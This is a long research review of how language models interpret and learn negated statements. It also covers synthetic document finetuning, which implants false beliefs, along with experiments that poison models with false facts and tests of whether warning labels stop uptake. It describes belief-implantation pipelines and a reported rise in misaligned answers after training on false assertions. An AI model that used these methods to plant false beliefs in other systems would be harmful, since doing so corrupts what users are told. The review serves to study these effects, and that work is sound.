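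They trained Gemma 3 12B this way on 14,951 pairs of factual questions. Repetition fell from 42 to 3 per cent on new questions from the same benchmark, and from 53 to 15 per cent on the other five benchmarks. Accuracy on the original questions did not fall, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a different answer of the right kind cut repetition about as much, but the model then gave almost the same reply every time. In a typical category, its most common answer made up about 92 per cent of its replies. When that was the answer to avoid, fine-tuning raised repetition from 66 to 81 per cent, while ALiT only reduced it to 60 per cent. Unlikelihood training and a method that teaches the model to prefer one answer over another nearly eliminated repetition on the original benchmark, but around half of the new answers were no longer of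 the right kind.

These methods improve how a model responds to negated questions about things it already knows, but none of them teaches it that a particular claim is false. The result for ordinary fine-tuning is still a warning for anyone teaching denials, because a model can score 97 per cent on avoiding the wrong answer while learning little more than a stock reply.

### Judging a negated statement

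In the third study, the models' only task was to classify statements as true or false. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further as assistants. The test used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (Bokaro is in India). The scores below are AUROC values for the models' own answers, converted from Laubrock's measure, and 0.5 again means guessing.

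| Model | Base model | Post-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four base models had trouble, and Apertus tended to rank the false statements above the true ones. The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. Post-training fixed the problem in all four. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released intermediate versions, this happened in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The examples for OLMo 2 included nearly 2,700 requests to judge statements true or false, and Laubrock estimates about 2,300 for Apertus, so both models had probably practised this task.

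Probes trained on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly in every base model, including those that answered badly. Laubrock takes this to mean that the models had combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result. The probes don't quite establish that, because every statement in the set contains "not". A probe could get a perfect score by detecting whether the city and country belong together and then reversing the answer, which requires no information about negation.

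Laubrock found further evidence for this when he trained probes on affirmative statements and applied them to the negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probes ranked most of the pairs backwards, with scores of about 0.18 and 0.16, so their direction tracked whether city and country matched, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the scores rose to about 0.69 and 0.98. Fine-tuning had therefore changed both what the models represented at the point of answering and how they answered.

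To find where the repair happens, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying activations halfway through the network, at the words after the statement ("Answer with one word …"), repaired the base model completely. In OLMo 2, part of the change arose earlier, in the representation of the statement itself. Copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 of 32 transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23 per cent.

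A high score in the table doesn't guarantee correct answers, because it measures only how a model ranks the statements. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to almost everything, which a model could do even if it ranked every pair correctly.

### Why the same model passes one test and fails another

After post-training, Gemma 3 12B ranked true and false negated statements almost perfectly in one study, but in another it repeated its original answer to 53 per cent of negated questions. Results for base models are similarly split. Qwen3 8B judged Laubrock's statements perfectly before any post-training, while a Qwen3 base model of about the same size chose the right word in only 56 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts. The studies used different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

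How well a model handles negation depends on whether it is judging a statement or completing one. To judge "The city of Bokaro is not in China", a model compares the city with the country given and reverses the result. To complete "The city of Bokaro is not in …", it has to find a country itself, and the strongest candidate is the one it should avoid. Post-training helps most with judging, for which developers supply examples. It doesn't fix completion, since all eight models that Yoon and colleagues tested had been post-trained and still had trouble with it.

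*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that accuracy in its 2026 tests differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". An error rate measured with one form of negation may not apply to another.

### What to subtract

Baseline error rates for negation vary widely. Yoon and colleagues found error rates of 32 to 87 per cent in free answers to negated factual prompts, depending on the model and format. When post-trained models judge whether simple negated statements are true or false, they put fewer than 2 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. A study should therefore measure the rate in its own model before training, using its own question format and facts the model already knows.

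Take a model trained on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" and many similar sentences, and then asked to complete the negated versions. Let a be the share of affirmative prompts on which it now gives the trained answer, and r the rate at which the untouched model repeats known answers under negation. If the trained facts behave like any others, it should give the trained answer to about a × r of the negated prompts. The errors that need another explanation are

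excess = e − a × r

where e is the rate observed. With invented figures of a = 0.98, r = 0.53 and e = 0.80, misreading accounts for about 0.52, and 0.28 is left over. The known facts should match the trained ones in how confident the model is, because repetition rises with confidence. If training has made "English" nearly certain, a baseline from facts the model half remembers will be too low, and the excess will look too big.

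When the training sentence contains "not", the correction for misreading depends on whether the test prompt contains it too. Consider a model trained on "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English". If the prompt is "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not …", misreading the "not" will draw the model towards its ordinary answer, "French", and it may fail the test despite having learned the denial. If the prompt is "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is …", there is no "not" to misread, so no correction is needed. An answer of "English" must then come from what the model had learned before this training or from the training itself.

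The model could still have misread the training sentence. The control described earlier, which puts that sentence in the prompt of the model before training, measures how often this happens. Only failures beyond that rate should be attributed to the training. Laubrock's results suggest that a post-trained model will rarely misread a sentence this plain.

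## What do models learn from sentences of the form "X is not Y"?

Learning from a negated sentence such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" is harder than understanding it in a prompt, because the model has to store the information in its weights and use it later without seeing the sentence. In controlled experiments, models memorised negated sentences almost perfectly but were much worse at inferring anything else from them. The experiments that best isolate the effect of the word "not" used BERT, which is small and old by current standards.

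### Why "English" after "is not" leaves "English" after "is" open

Leaving aside the words that name the subject, the training penalty for the Darrieux sentence has two parts:

−log P("not" | "… mother tongue is") − log P("English" | "… mother tongue is not")

The probability of "English" directly after "is" appears in neither part. The table shows, with invented numbers, two models that training could produce.

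| Next word | Before training | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" after "is" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "French" after "is" | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| "English" after "is" | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Anything else after "is" | 0.34 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| "English" after "is not" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Training reduced the penalty from about 6.9 to 0.07 for both models, so by this measure they have learned the sentence equally well. But when they continue "is" with something other than "not", model A outputs "English" 5 per cent of the time and model B 75 per cent, so only model B leaks.

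Both models have memorised "not" as the next word after "is", which leaves at most 0.02 of the probability there for "English". That limit doesn't apply when someone asks "What is her mother tongue?"

Training can still change "English" after "is" indirectly, because the same weights produce both predictions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives an approximation for how one training step on a prompt x with answer y changes the predictions on another prompt x′:

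Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here π is the model's probability and η is the step size. G is the slope of the penalty with respect to the scores on the trained prompt. K measures how much a weight change made for x also changes the scores on x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

Suppose training raises the score of "English" by 2 after "is not", and half of that increase carries over to "is". The odds of "English" after "is" are then multiplied by e, about 2.7, which raises its probability from 5 to about 12.5 per cent. If the model had already learned that words that fit after "is not" are usually wrong after "is", the carry-over could be negative, making "English" less likely after "is". A positive carry-over is plausible because the two prompts differ by a single word, but only experiments can show whether it is positive or negative.

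### Memorising a sentence and learning from it

A model may be able to repeat a sentence but not answer a rewording of it, or answer a rewording but not infer what follows from it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested these three abilities separately. They resumed training OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They measured the probability the model gave to a target phrase in a sentence copied from the passage, in a paraphrase of that sentence, and in a new sentence that required combining several statements from the passage.

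Each time the model was trained on a passage, the probability rose most for the copied sentence, less for the paraphrase and least for the new sentence. When the researchers reworded the passage each time instead of repeating it, the gap between the copied sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared. Repeating identical text produced larger gains at first, but those gains faded faster.

All of these facts were affirmative. Negated statements need an extra precaution, as the following tests for the Darrieux sentence show.

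| Ability | Prompt | Correct response | Could an association between Darrieux and English produce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising | "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not …" | "English" | Yes |
| Rewording, with "not" | "The language Darrieux grew up speaking was not …" | "English" | Yes |
| Rewording, without "not" | "Did Darrieux grow up speaking English?" | "No" | No |
| Drawing a consequence | "A biography calls Darrieux a native English speaker. Is that accurate?" | "No" | No |

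Correctly completing a paraphrase of an affirmative fact is reasonable evidence that a model has learned more than the wording. Evidence that it has learned a negated fact has to come from prompts it would answer differently if it had only learned to associate X with Y.

### BERT on a diet of "is" and "is not"

Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language to test whether models handle negation badly because they see too little of it. Half the sentences had the form "x is a" and half had the form "x is not a". The language had 200 subjects in 10 groups of 20, and 20 adjectives in 10 pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". All members of a group had the same properties, so if a group was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true of every member.

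For 70 per cent of the subjects, the training text contained all the true sentences, both affirmative and negated. For the rest, it contained only the affirmative or only the negated sentences, and the missing ones became the test. A model trained on "x is good" could therefore infer "x is not bad" either from good and bad being opposites or from other members of the same group being both good and not bad.

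BERT filled in the missing adjective correctly in about 90 per cent of the sentences it had seen and 20 per cent of those it had not. Both figures were the same for affirmative and negated sentences. So BERT could memorise "x is not bad" as easily as "x is good", but it was equally poor at inferring either one from the other, even with plenty of negation in the training data. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since performance on the test sentences stayed at about the same level throughout training.

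Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, making the false ones by adding or removing "not". BERT classified the unseen sentences with 100 per cent accuracy. This shows that it could learn how "not" worked in this language, but the result isn't directly comparable with the 20 per cent. In the new task, the model saw the adjective instead of having to supply one, and its training included false sentences labelled as false. Either change could have helped. Laubrock's base models improved in a similar way after supervised fine-tuning that included true/false judgments.

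The simplicity of the language probably also contributed to the perfect score. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) introduced a large set of natural sentences for testing negation. It found that fine-tuning larger models on negative sentences improved their performance, but that they still generalised poorly.

### If Jupiter is big, it is not small

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) looked more closely at the step between affirmative and negated sentences. They trained BERT from scratch on artificial facts that followed a logical rule, with a separate corpus for each rule. The negation rule linked pairs such as "Jupiter is big" and "Jupiter is not small". The vocabulary contained 5,000 subjects, 500 relations (the role that "is" plays in the example) and 1,000 attributes.

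The training text contained both facts from 90 per cent of the pairs. For the rest, it contained only one fact, and the researchers held back the other for testing. To complete "Jupiter is not …", BERT had to use the training fact that Jupiter was big and the opposition between "big" and "small", which it could learn from the complete pairs.

BERT completed 99.98 per cent of the training facts correctly but 20.54 per cent of the held-out ones. It did much better on held-out facts with some other rules. It got 98.28 per cent right when two relations meant the same thing, such as "can" and "is able to", and 80.53 per cent when one fact implied several others, as being a mammal implies having hair.

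Reducing the vocabulary from 1,000 attributes to 125 greatly raised precision on the negation rule, to 91 per cent. This left an eighth as many opposites to learn, so each pair would appear about eight times as often in a text of the same length. Kassner and colleagues attribute the improvement to having fewer combinations, which they say makes negation more like the implication rule that BERT could already learn.

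To test whether BERT's score of 91 per cent reflected an understanding of "not", Kassner and colleagues added a second set of attributes that had no opposites. They trained BERT on random facts about these attributes, some with "not" and some without, then tested it on the same facts with the "not" added or removed. In 38 per cent of cases, BERT tended to complete both "x is …" and "x is not …" with the same attribute, although it had seen only one of these sentences in training. It could still use the opposites it had learned. They concluded that BERT can learn from co-occurrence that "small" follows "not" for things that are "big", without acquiring a general concept of negation.

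Some of those 38 per cent are leaks in the strict sense, where the model trained on "x is not b" and then asserted "x is b". In the rest, it trained on "x is b" and then asserted "x is not b". The published figure combines the two. In the other 62 per cent, BERT may have chosen a different word for unrelated reasons, so those cases don't show that it understood the negation.

The study's results for symmetry show why such a check is necessary. BERT got 98.40 per cent of held-out facts right for relations that work in both directions, such as "is married to". But it was treating every relation as if it worked in both directions, and the test contained no cases that would have exposed this. When the researchers added relations that never work in both directions, BERT treated only about 15 per cent of the test cases as one-way.

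The result for attributes without opposites is more relevant to most denials. A model can learn that "small" and "big" are opposites, and so answer correctly about "not small" without learning what "not" means. But English has no opposite among languages, so a model trained on "her mother tongue is not English" can't use a learned pair and has to learn what the negation rules out.

Both BERT experiments trained a new model on a tiny artificial language, so it could learn what "not" meant only from those sentences. They show that training a model to predict missing words doesn't guarantee that it will interpret "not" correctly, even when half the training sentences are negated. A current model has already trained on a vast number of ordinary sentences containing "not" before fine-tuning, so it might interpret a new one correctly while learning from it.

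### A person with an unfamiliar name

A small experiment with a pretrained model comes closer to ordinary fine-tuning. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies whether models learn to rely more on definitions marked with a tag that has proved reliable. The definitions link a made-up name to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. In a side experiment described in a footnote, the researchers replaced the tags with "is" and "is not" and fine-tuned a model on these definitions alone.

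They then asked who the made-up name referred to, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", and about the person's attributes, such as the country where xyz had lived. In both cases they counted how often the model answered as if the made-up name referred to the famous person. A high score is therefore the right result when the statement used "is" and the wrong result when it used "is not".

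On the naming questions, the model learned the "is" definitions better than the "is not" ones, so "not" made some difference. The "is" definitions had no such advantage on the questions about attributes. After learning that xyz was not Cleopatra, the model was apparently no less likely to give xyz Cleopatra's attributes than if it had learned that xyz was Cleopatra.

That would be a striking leak, because the training text never stated those conclusions. But the footnote gives no figures, and the two scores would also be similar if the model barely used either kind of definition to answer questions about attributes. This is quite possible, since the model had no practice in answering questions about made-up names before the test. In the main experiments, a first round of fine-tuning provided that practice. Models in those experiments could also guess some attributes, such as a person's gender,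 without having seen any definition.

### Fine-tuning newer models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights each, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2 7B, on short denials to make them unlearn facts. The training examples paired a question with an answer that contradicted the original one, such as "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is not Paris." They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, usually with between 0.1% and 1% as many weights as the model.

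The researchers mixed the denials with replacements such as "The capital of France is Lyon." They used a language model to generate the answers, filtered out vague ones, and limited how many could share the same wording. They report that the method was about as effective as full fine-tuning and editing methods and cost roughly a tenth as much.

We can infer little from this about what the models learned from the denials. A model can stop answering "Paris" because it has learned to answer "Lyon", and that counts as successful unlearning. To isolate the effect of "not", one would have to train a copy of the model on the denials alone and another on the replacements alone. *LUNE* also describes its training objective inconsistently. The text describes it as reducing the probability of undesired answers, but the formula is the ordinary penalty −log P(y⁻ | x), where y⁻ is the contradicting answer.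 Minimising this penalty makes "The capital of France is not Paris" more likely, including the word "Paris" after "is not", as in the Darrieux example.

The question-and-answer format has one advantage over plain statements because it trains the model to deny the claim when someone asks about it. The model might not deny the claim when the question is worded differently, though, and it might not answer "no" to "Is Paris the capital of France?"

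Better controlled evidence on how recent models learn from short statements comes from tests with affirmative facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on information with putting the same information in its prompt. One of their tests used descriptions of invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of …". They trained the model on sentences that began with the name, then asked it to choose the right name for a description.

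With all the sentences in its prompt, the model was almost always right, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong and did much worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always chose names it had been trained to produce for other celebrities, whatever the description said. Some of the training sentences about those celebrities ended with their names. The model's choice depended more on whether it had been trained to predict a name than on the context in which the name had appeared. Training on "her mother tongue is not English" also teaches a model to predict "English", so the same tendency could lead it to produce that word after "her mother tongue is".

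The same study tested logical consequences with nonsense words. For example, after training on "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to pick out "All troff are yomp" from statements using "all", "some" and "no". The model scored above chance after fine-tuning, but did much better when the facts were in the prompt instead. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model partly relied on word patterns, because a chain of sentences with "all" often leads to the right answer by association. Such patterns fail for most other kinds of syllogism.

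Gemini reversed facts better when they belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge about invented categories and their properties, and fine-tuning alone then gave above-chance results. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model can also infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to connect eagles with birds, even if it never saw "eagles are birds". An isolated denial allows few such inferences because so little follows from it.

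### Raising a claim and lowering its negation

If models treated a statement and its negation as opposite answers to one question, making one more credible would make the other less credible by the same amount. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, provides a rough test. Its author trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true. The author used a probe, trained on both affirmative and negated sentences, to estimate how likely each model considered consequences of the claim and the negations of those consequences. For example, one false claim was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet, and one of its consequences was that schools had updated their science curricula.

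This table shows how the average probability changed for three of the models.

| Training documents | Model | Consequences | Their negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8B | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 8B | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In a consistent model, the two changes in each row would be equal and opposite. In the smaller baking model, the consequences became much more credible while their negations hardly changed. In the mathematics model, the negations moved more. The exact figures don't matter much, because there were only 20 statements of each kind for each claim and a probe measures belief imperfectly. But they suggest that training on one version of a statement can leave belief in the other version partly unchanged. If this also holds in reverse, making "not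 English" more credible might not make "English" less credible by the same amount.

### Saying it in one format and rejecting it in another

A more recent study shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on the type of question. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. On new questions from the same subjects, the model gave answers about as wrong as those it had trained on. But when the researchers offered it a choice between a wrong answer and the correct one, it still assigned a higher probability to the correct one.

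The researchers then trained the model on false outcomes of 12 real news events, one at a time. In one version, a language model wrote the training examples under an instruction to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In another, the examples described a world in which the outcome had happened, along with its consequences. The researchers removed the instructions from the examples before training. Models trained on either version asserted the false outcome. A probe usually rated the false outcome as more credible than the true one after training on the fuller description, but did so less often after training on plain assertions.

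Training on assertions that the model still represented as false also led it to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It gave them more often when it still represented the true outcome more strongly. In the mathematics experiment, the share of such answers rose from 4 per cent with mildly wrong training answers to over 60 per cent with the most wrong ones. For 11 of the 12 news events, the version with consequences caused less misalignment than plain assertion.

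Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not train on negated sentences, but anyone teaching a denial by repeating a short sentence faces the same risk. If the model firmly believes the claim, it may learn to output "not English" in the trained format and still rely on "English" elsewhere. Like a plain assertion, a short negated sentence gives no account of how the world would be different. Longer training documents can supply one by explaining where the false claim came from, why it is wrong and what is true instead.

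## Does labelling a document as false stop a model from absorbing its claim?

A document that denies a false claim usually mentions it more often than a single negated sentence does. The quickest way to produce such a document is to add a warning to the top of one that presents the claim as true. In the most direct tests, models absorbed plausible claims about as readily with the warning as without it. Labels had more effect when earlier training had taught the model what they meant. In a separate study, correcting the text itself greatly reduced how often the model repeated the claim.

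### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the SDF method that Slocum and colleagues later built on. They begin with a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, it might explain how professional bakers settled on that temperature. They condense the description into key facts, and a language model then works through four steps for each fact:

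1. It lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks.
2. It turns each kind into ideas for specific documents.
3. It writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticises and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

The researchers then fine-tune the model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text, usually using 40,000 documents once each. In Slocum and colleagues' version, a document averages about 500 tokens, so the model trains on roughly 20 million tokens about a single claim. They also start each document with a fixed marker that the model is not trained to predict. Without the marker and the ordinary web pages mixed into the training data, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

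A document's consistency with the universe context matters more than its realism. Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a drastic difference. In June 2025 they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that documents worked much better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly, while realism made little difference.

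A denial document differs from this usual input because it has to contain both the claim and its rejection. The standard method would tend to remove the rejection, since the rewriting step is partly meant to delete sentences that state the true fact. One way around this is to add a warning to the finished documents and leave them otherwise unchanged. The other is to write a new universe context in which people know that the claim is false. For Danielle Darrieux, it might say that an early studio biography wrongly gave her mother tongue as English and that later reference works corrected it. Every document would then be consistent with the denial, though each would still mention the mistake. Slocum and colleagues test only the first approach.

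### Repetition and plausibility

A label has to counteract more when the same text would affect the model strongly without it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the models typically absorbed the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. With 10,000 documents, models asserted the more plausible claims most of the time, but adding more still increased belief in the egregious ones. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible claims but not for egregious ones. For example, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones reduced belief on open questions from 80 to 50 per cent for the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it.

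Short, bare statements can change a model's answer with far less text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 such statements per country, their two smallest models each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. After 1,000, both did in every case. Where the smallest model still preferred the true capital after 500 statements, the true capital's average lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token.

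These models made little use of what they had learned, however. Tian and Rizoiu designed a game in which a model answers seven yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. After training on 1,000 statements, all eight models in the study preferred the false capital at least 95 per cent of the time when tested directly. But in the game, the rule picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

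The amount of competing true text also matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of true and false statements about the same well-known facts, such as whether the fastest animal is the cheetah or the tiger. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. The models' preferences tended to flip abruptly after a long period without visible change. One possible reason is that the true answer's lead shrinks steadily, as Tian and Rizoiu found, but the model's answer changes only when the false one overtakes it.

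Studies seem to conflict on whether implausible claims are harder to implant. Wang and colleagues found that claims were harder to implant the more they contradicted what the model already knew. Slocum and colleagues could predict much of the variation in how well claims were implanted from the probability that the original model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question (r² was near 0.6 on most tests). Yet Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones. The LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* similarly reports that, among statements related to the implanted claims, those with the most extreme initial probabilities moved the furthest.

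Separating how far a belief moves from where it ends up resolves part of the conflict. In the post's 8-billion-weight model, the probability of the baking claim rose by 0.38, from 0.09 to 0.47, while that of the claim about a new dwarf planet rose by only 0.09, from 0.85 to 0.94. The comparison isn't clean, because the author used 40,000 documents for the baking claim and 60,000 for the planet claim.

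### A warning at the top of the page

Slocum and colleagues put two kinds of warning above every synthetic document. The first said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. The second added a summary of the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. They also tried synthetic conversations instead of documents, and in some versions told the model to pretend the false account was true. They removed all these signals before testing.

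| Signal during training | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General warning above documents | Less uptake | Little or no change |
| Warning that identifies the false parts, above documents | Less uptake | Little or no change |
| General warning in conversations | Less uptake | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, above documents | No uptake | Less uptake when the model had to compare both accounts |
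| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | No uptake | No uptake |

Making the warning more conspicuous didn't help. Even the warning "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" reduced uptake only for egregious claims. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised that the contents were false. This resembles the control described earlier, in which the untouched model sees the training text in its prompt. The result suggests that the failure arises in training rather than from an inability to understand the warning.

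The result is weaker than it looks for claims about events after the model's training data ends. The researchers had chosen surprising true events, so the original model often found the false versions plausible already. A model could therefore score highly on these claims without absorbing much from the labelled documents. This objection is weaker for subtle technical falsehoods and earlier events, where the model had some contrary knowledge.

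Training a model on a description of the method beforehand made no difference either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) before giving it the synthetic documents, and it absorbed the false claims as before. The original Llama model also rated many of the unlabelled documents as obviously synthetic, almost as obviously as those with a warning, but training on them still changed its answers.

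The instruction to pretend is the exception. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it puts the model into a role, so that training changes how the model plays the role but not its ordinary answers. In the conversations, though, the instruction came with the whole false account, so the model may also have learned less because it could predict much of the text by copying from its prompt. When a model already predicts a word well, the training penalty is small and the weights change little. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the more detailed warning also contained a summary of the false account and had little effect on plausible claims. The evidence for the role-play explanation is weak without a test that puts the whole false account in the conversation with a warning but no instruction to pretend.

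All these documents were also written to be persuasive. A 500-token article arguing for a claim, with a short warning above it, is very different from a 500-token article explaining that the claim is a myth. We can therefore draw a conclusion about warnings from the table, but not about how well a model would learn from a thorough rebuttal.

### Why a warning may not stay attached to the claim

A simplified example shows how training can separate a claim from its warning. Suppose a language model's score for "English" as Darrieux's mother tongue is a + b in a text with a warning and a in a text without one. Here, a represents what the model has learned about Darrieux in general, and b represents what it has learned that applies only to texts with warnings.

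Training on documents with warnings raises a + b. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the penalty, and a and b affect the penalty equally, so both rise by the same amount. If a + b has to rise by 4, each rises by 2. When someone later asks about Darrieux without a warning, the score for "English" is still 2 higher than before, which multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4.

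To keep *a* low, the training data also needs texts about Darrieux that have no warning and in which "English" is the wrong answer. Then *b* alone can fit the documents with warnings. A real network has billions of weights, so the split will rarely be equal, but documents with warnings still don't train the model to store the claim only as something that appears after warnings.

In Slocum and colleagues' standard method, every synthetic document carries a marker that the web pages lack. The model learns to bring up the implanted claim less often when the marker is absent. But the web pages don't contradict the claim, so the model still asserts it when asked about it directly, even without the marker.

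### Tags that acquire a meaning

A label should have more effect if the model has already learned that texts with that label are wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this using random six-character strings as labels, so that the labels meant nothing to the model beforehand. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions linking made-up names to famous people. Each definition began with one of two labels, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the label and "xyz" is the made-up name.

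In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of made-up names and on questions and answers about them. For 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and the answers agreed with it. If the definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers might say that xyz was a queen. For another 1,000, the definition had the unreliable tag and the answers were wrong about the person it named. If the definition said that abc was Socrates, the answers might say that abc had lived in the UK. The definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them through its weights.

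The second stage contained only definitions, for new names and new people, with 320 people for each tag. There were no questions to show which definitions to trust, so the tags were the only clue. When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model's answers fitted the definitions more often for names defined with the reliable tag. The gap was small but consistent over 20 runs with different random tags. The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had memorised them about equally well but used them differently.

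They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They also found the effect in other language models, including LLaMA-2 7B, and in a small image classifier. Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion weights and grew stronger with size.

Definitions with the unreliable tag still had some influence on the model's answers, even in the first stage, where the training answers contradicted them. Other made-up names had questions and answers but no definition. If the model had disregarded the definitions tagged unreliable, it should have answered new questions equally well for both groups, but it did slightly worse on the names with false definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the likely reason is "association by proximity", meaning that the made-up name and the famous person had appeared side by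 side. A model could form the same kind of association from a training text that places Darrieux next to "English", whatever label the text carries.

The tags' effect depended on how often they were right and on the word order of the definitions. When each tag was right only half the time, the model treated them the same. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, they outweighed the evidence in the answers, and the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. The effect was clearest when the famous person came last in the definition. When the tag came at the end, the effect was weaker for questions about attributes and absent for questions asking who the name referred to. This fits the earlier point that a label placed after a claim comes too late to affect how the model predicts the claim.

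In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that hadn't appeared in training before. Unexpectedly, the model was better at identifying who a name referred to when the definition had this new tag than when it had the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the effect disappeared when they combined the two stages. Until someone explains it, we can't tell how much of the gap between the two original tags comes from the model learning more from definitions with the reliable tag, and how much from it learning less from those with the unreliable tag.

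### Two explanations for the tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which could both be true. The first is gradient alignment. A gradient is the list of slopes showing how the penalty on an example would change with each weight. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a question about the same name. A training step of size η on the definition changes the penalty on the question by roughly

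−η g_D · g_Q

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer, but if they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without affecting the answer. According to this hypothesis, the first stage leads to weights at which the gradients align better for the reliable tag, because definitions with that tag agree with the answers.

The researchers checked this before the second stage by computing gradients for the new definitions and their questions, without training on either. The gradients for definitions and questions were more closely aligned when the definitions had the reliable tag, so the model was already set to learn more from those definitions than from ones with the other tag.

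Why training would produce such weights is less certain. Earlier work showed that training on small batches of examples favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The tag effect also weakened with larger batches and practically vanished when each step used almost all the data. But in that case the model also did worse on everything, so the experiment can't establish the cause.

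The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways, and learn in the first stage to retrieve only the reliable ones when answering. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to identify a definition's tag from the model's activations on a question about the name. When the tag came first, the probe could not identify it, or even detect whether the name had a definition. This makes it unlikely that the model recalls the tag while answering and then uses the definition only if the tag marks it as reliable.

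The probe succeeded when the made-up name came before the tag, probably because the model had to predict the tag from the name and so learned to connect them. The name, tag and person appear in the same order as the subject, negation and claim in "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English". The model can therefore learn to connect the subject with the negation in that sentence, which it can't do when "The following is false" comes first. The experiment doesn't show that the model would use that connection to deny anything.

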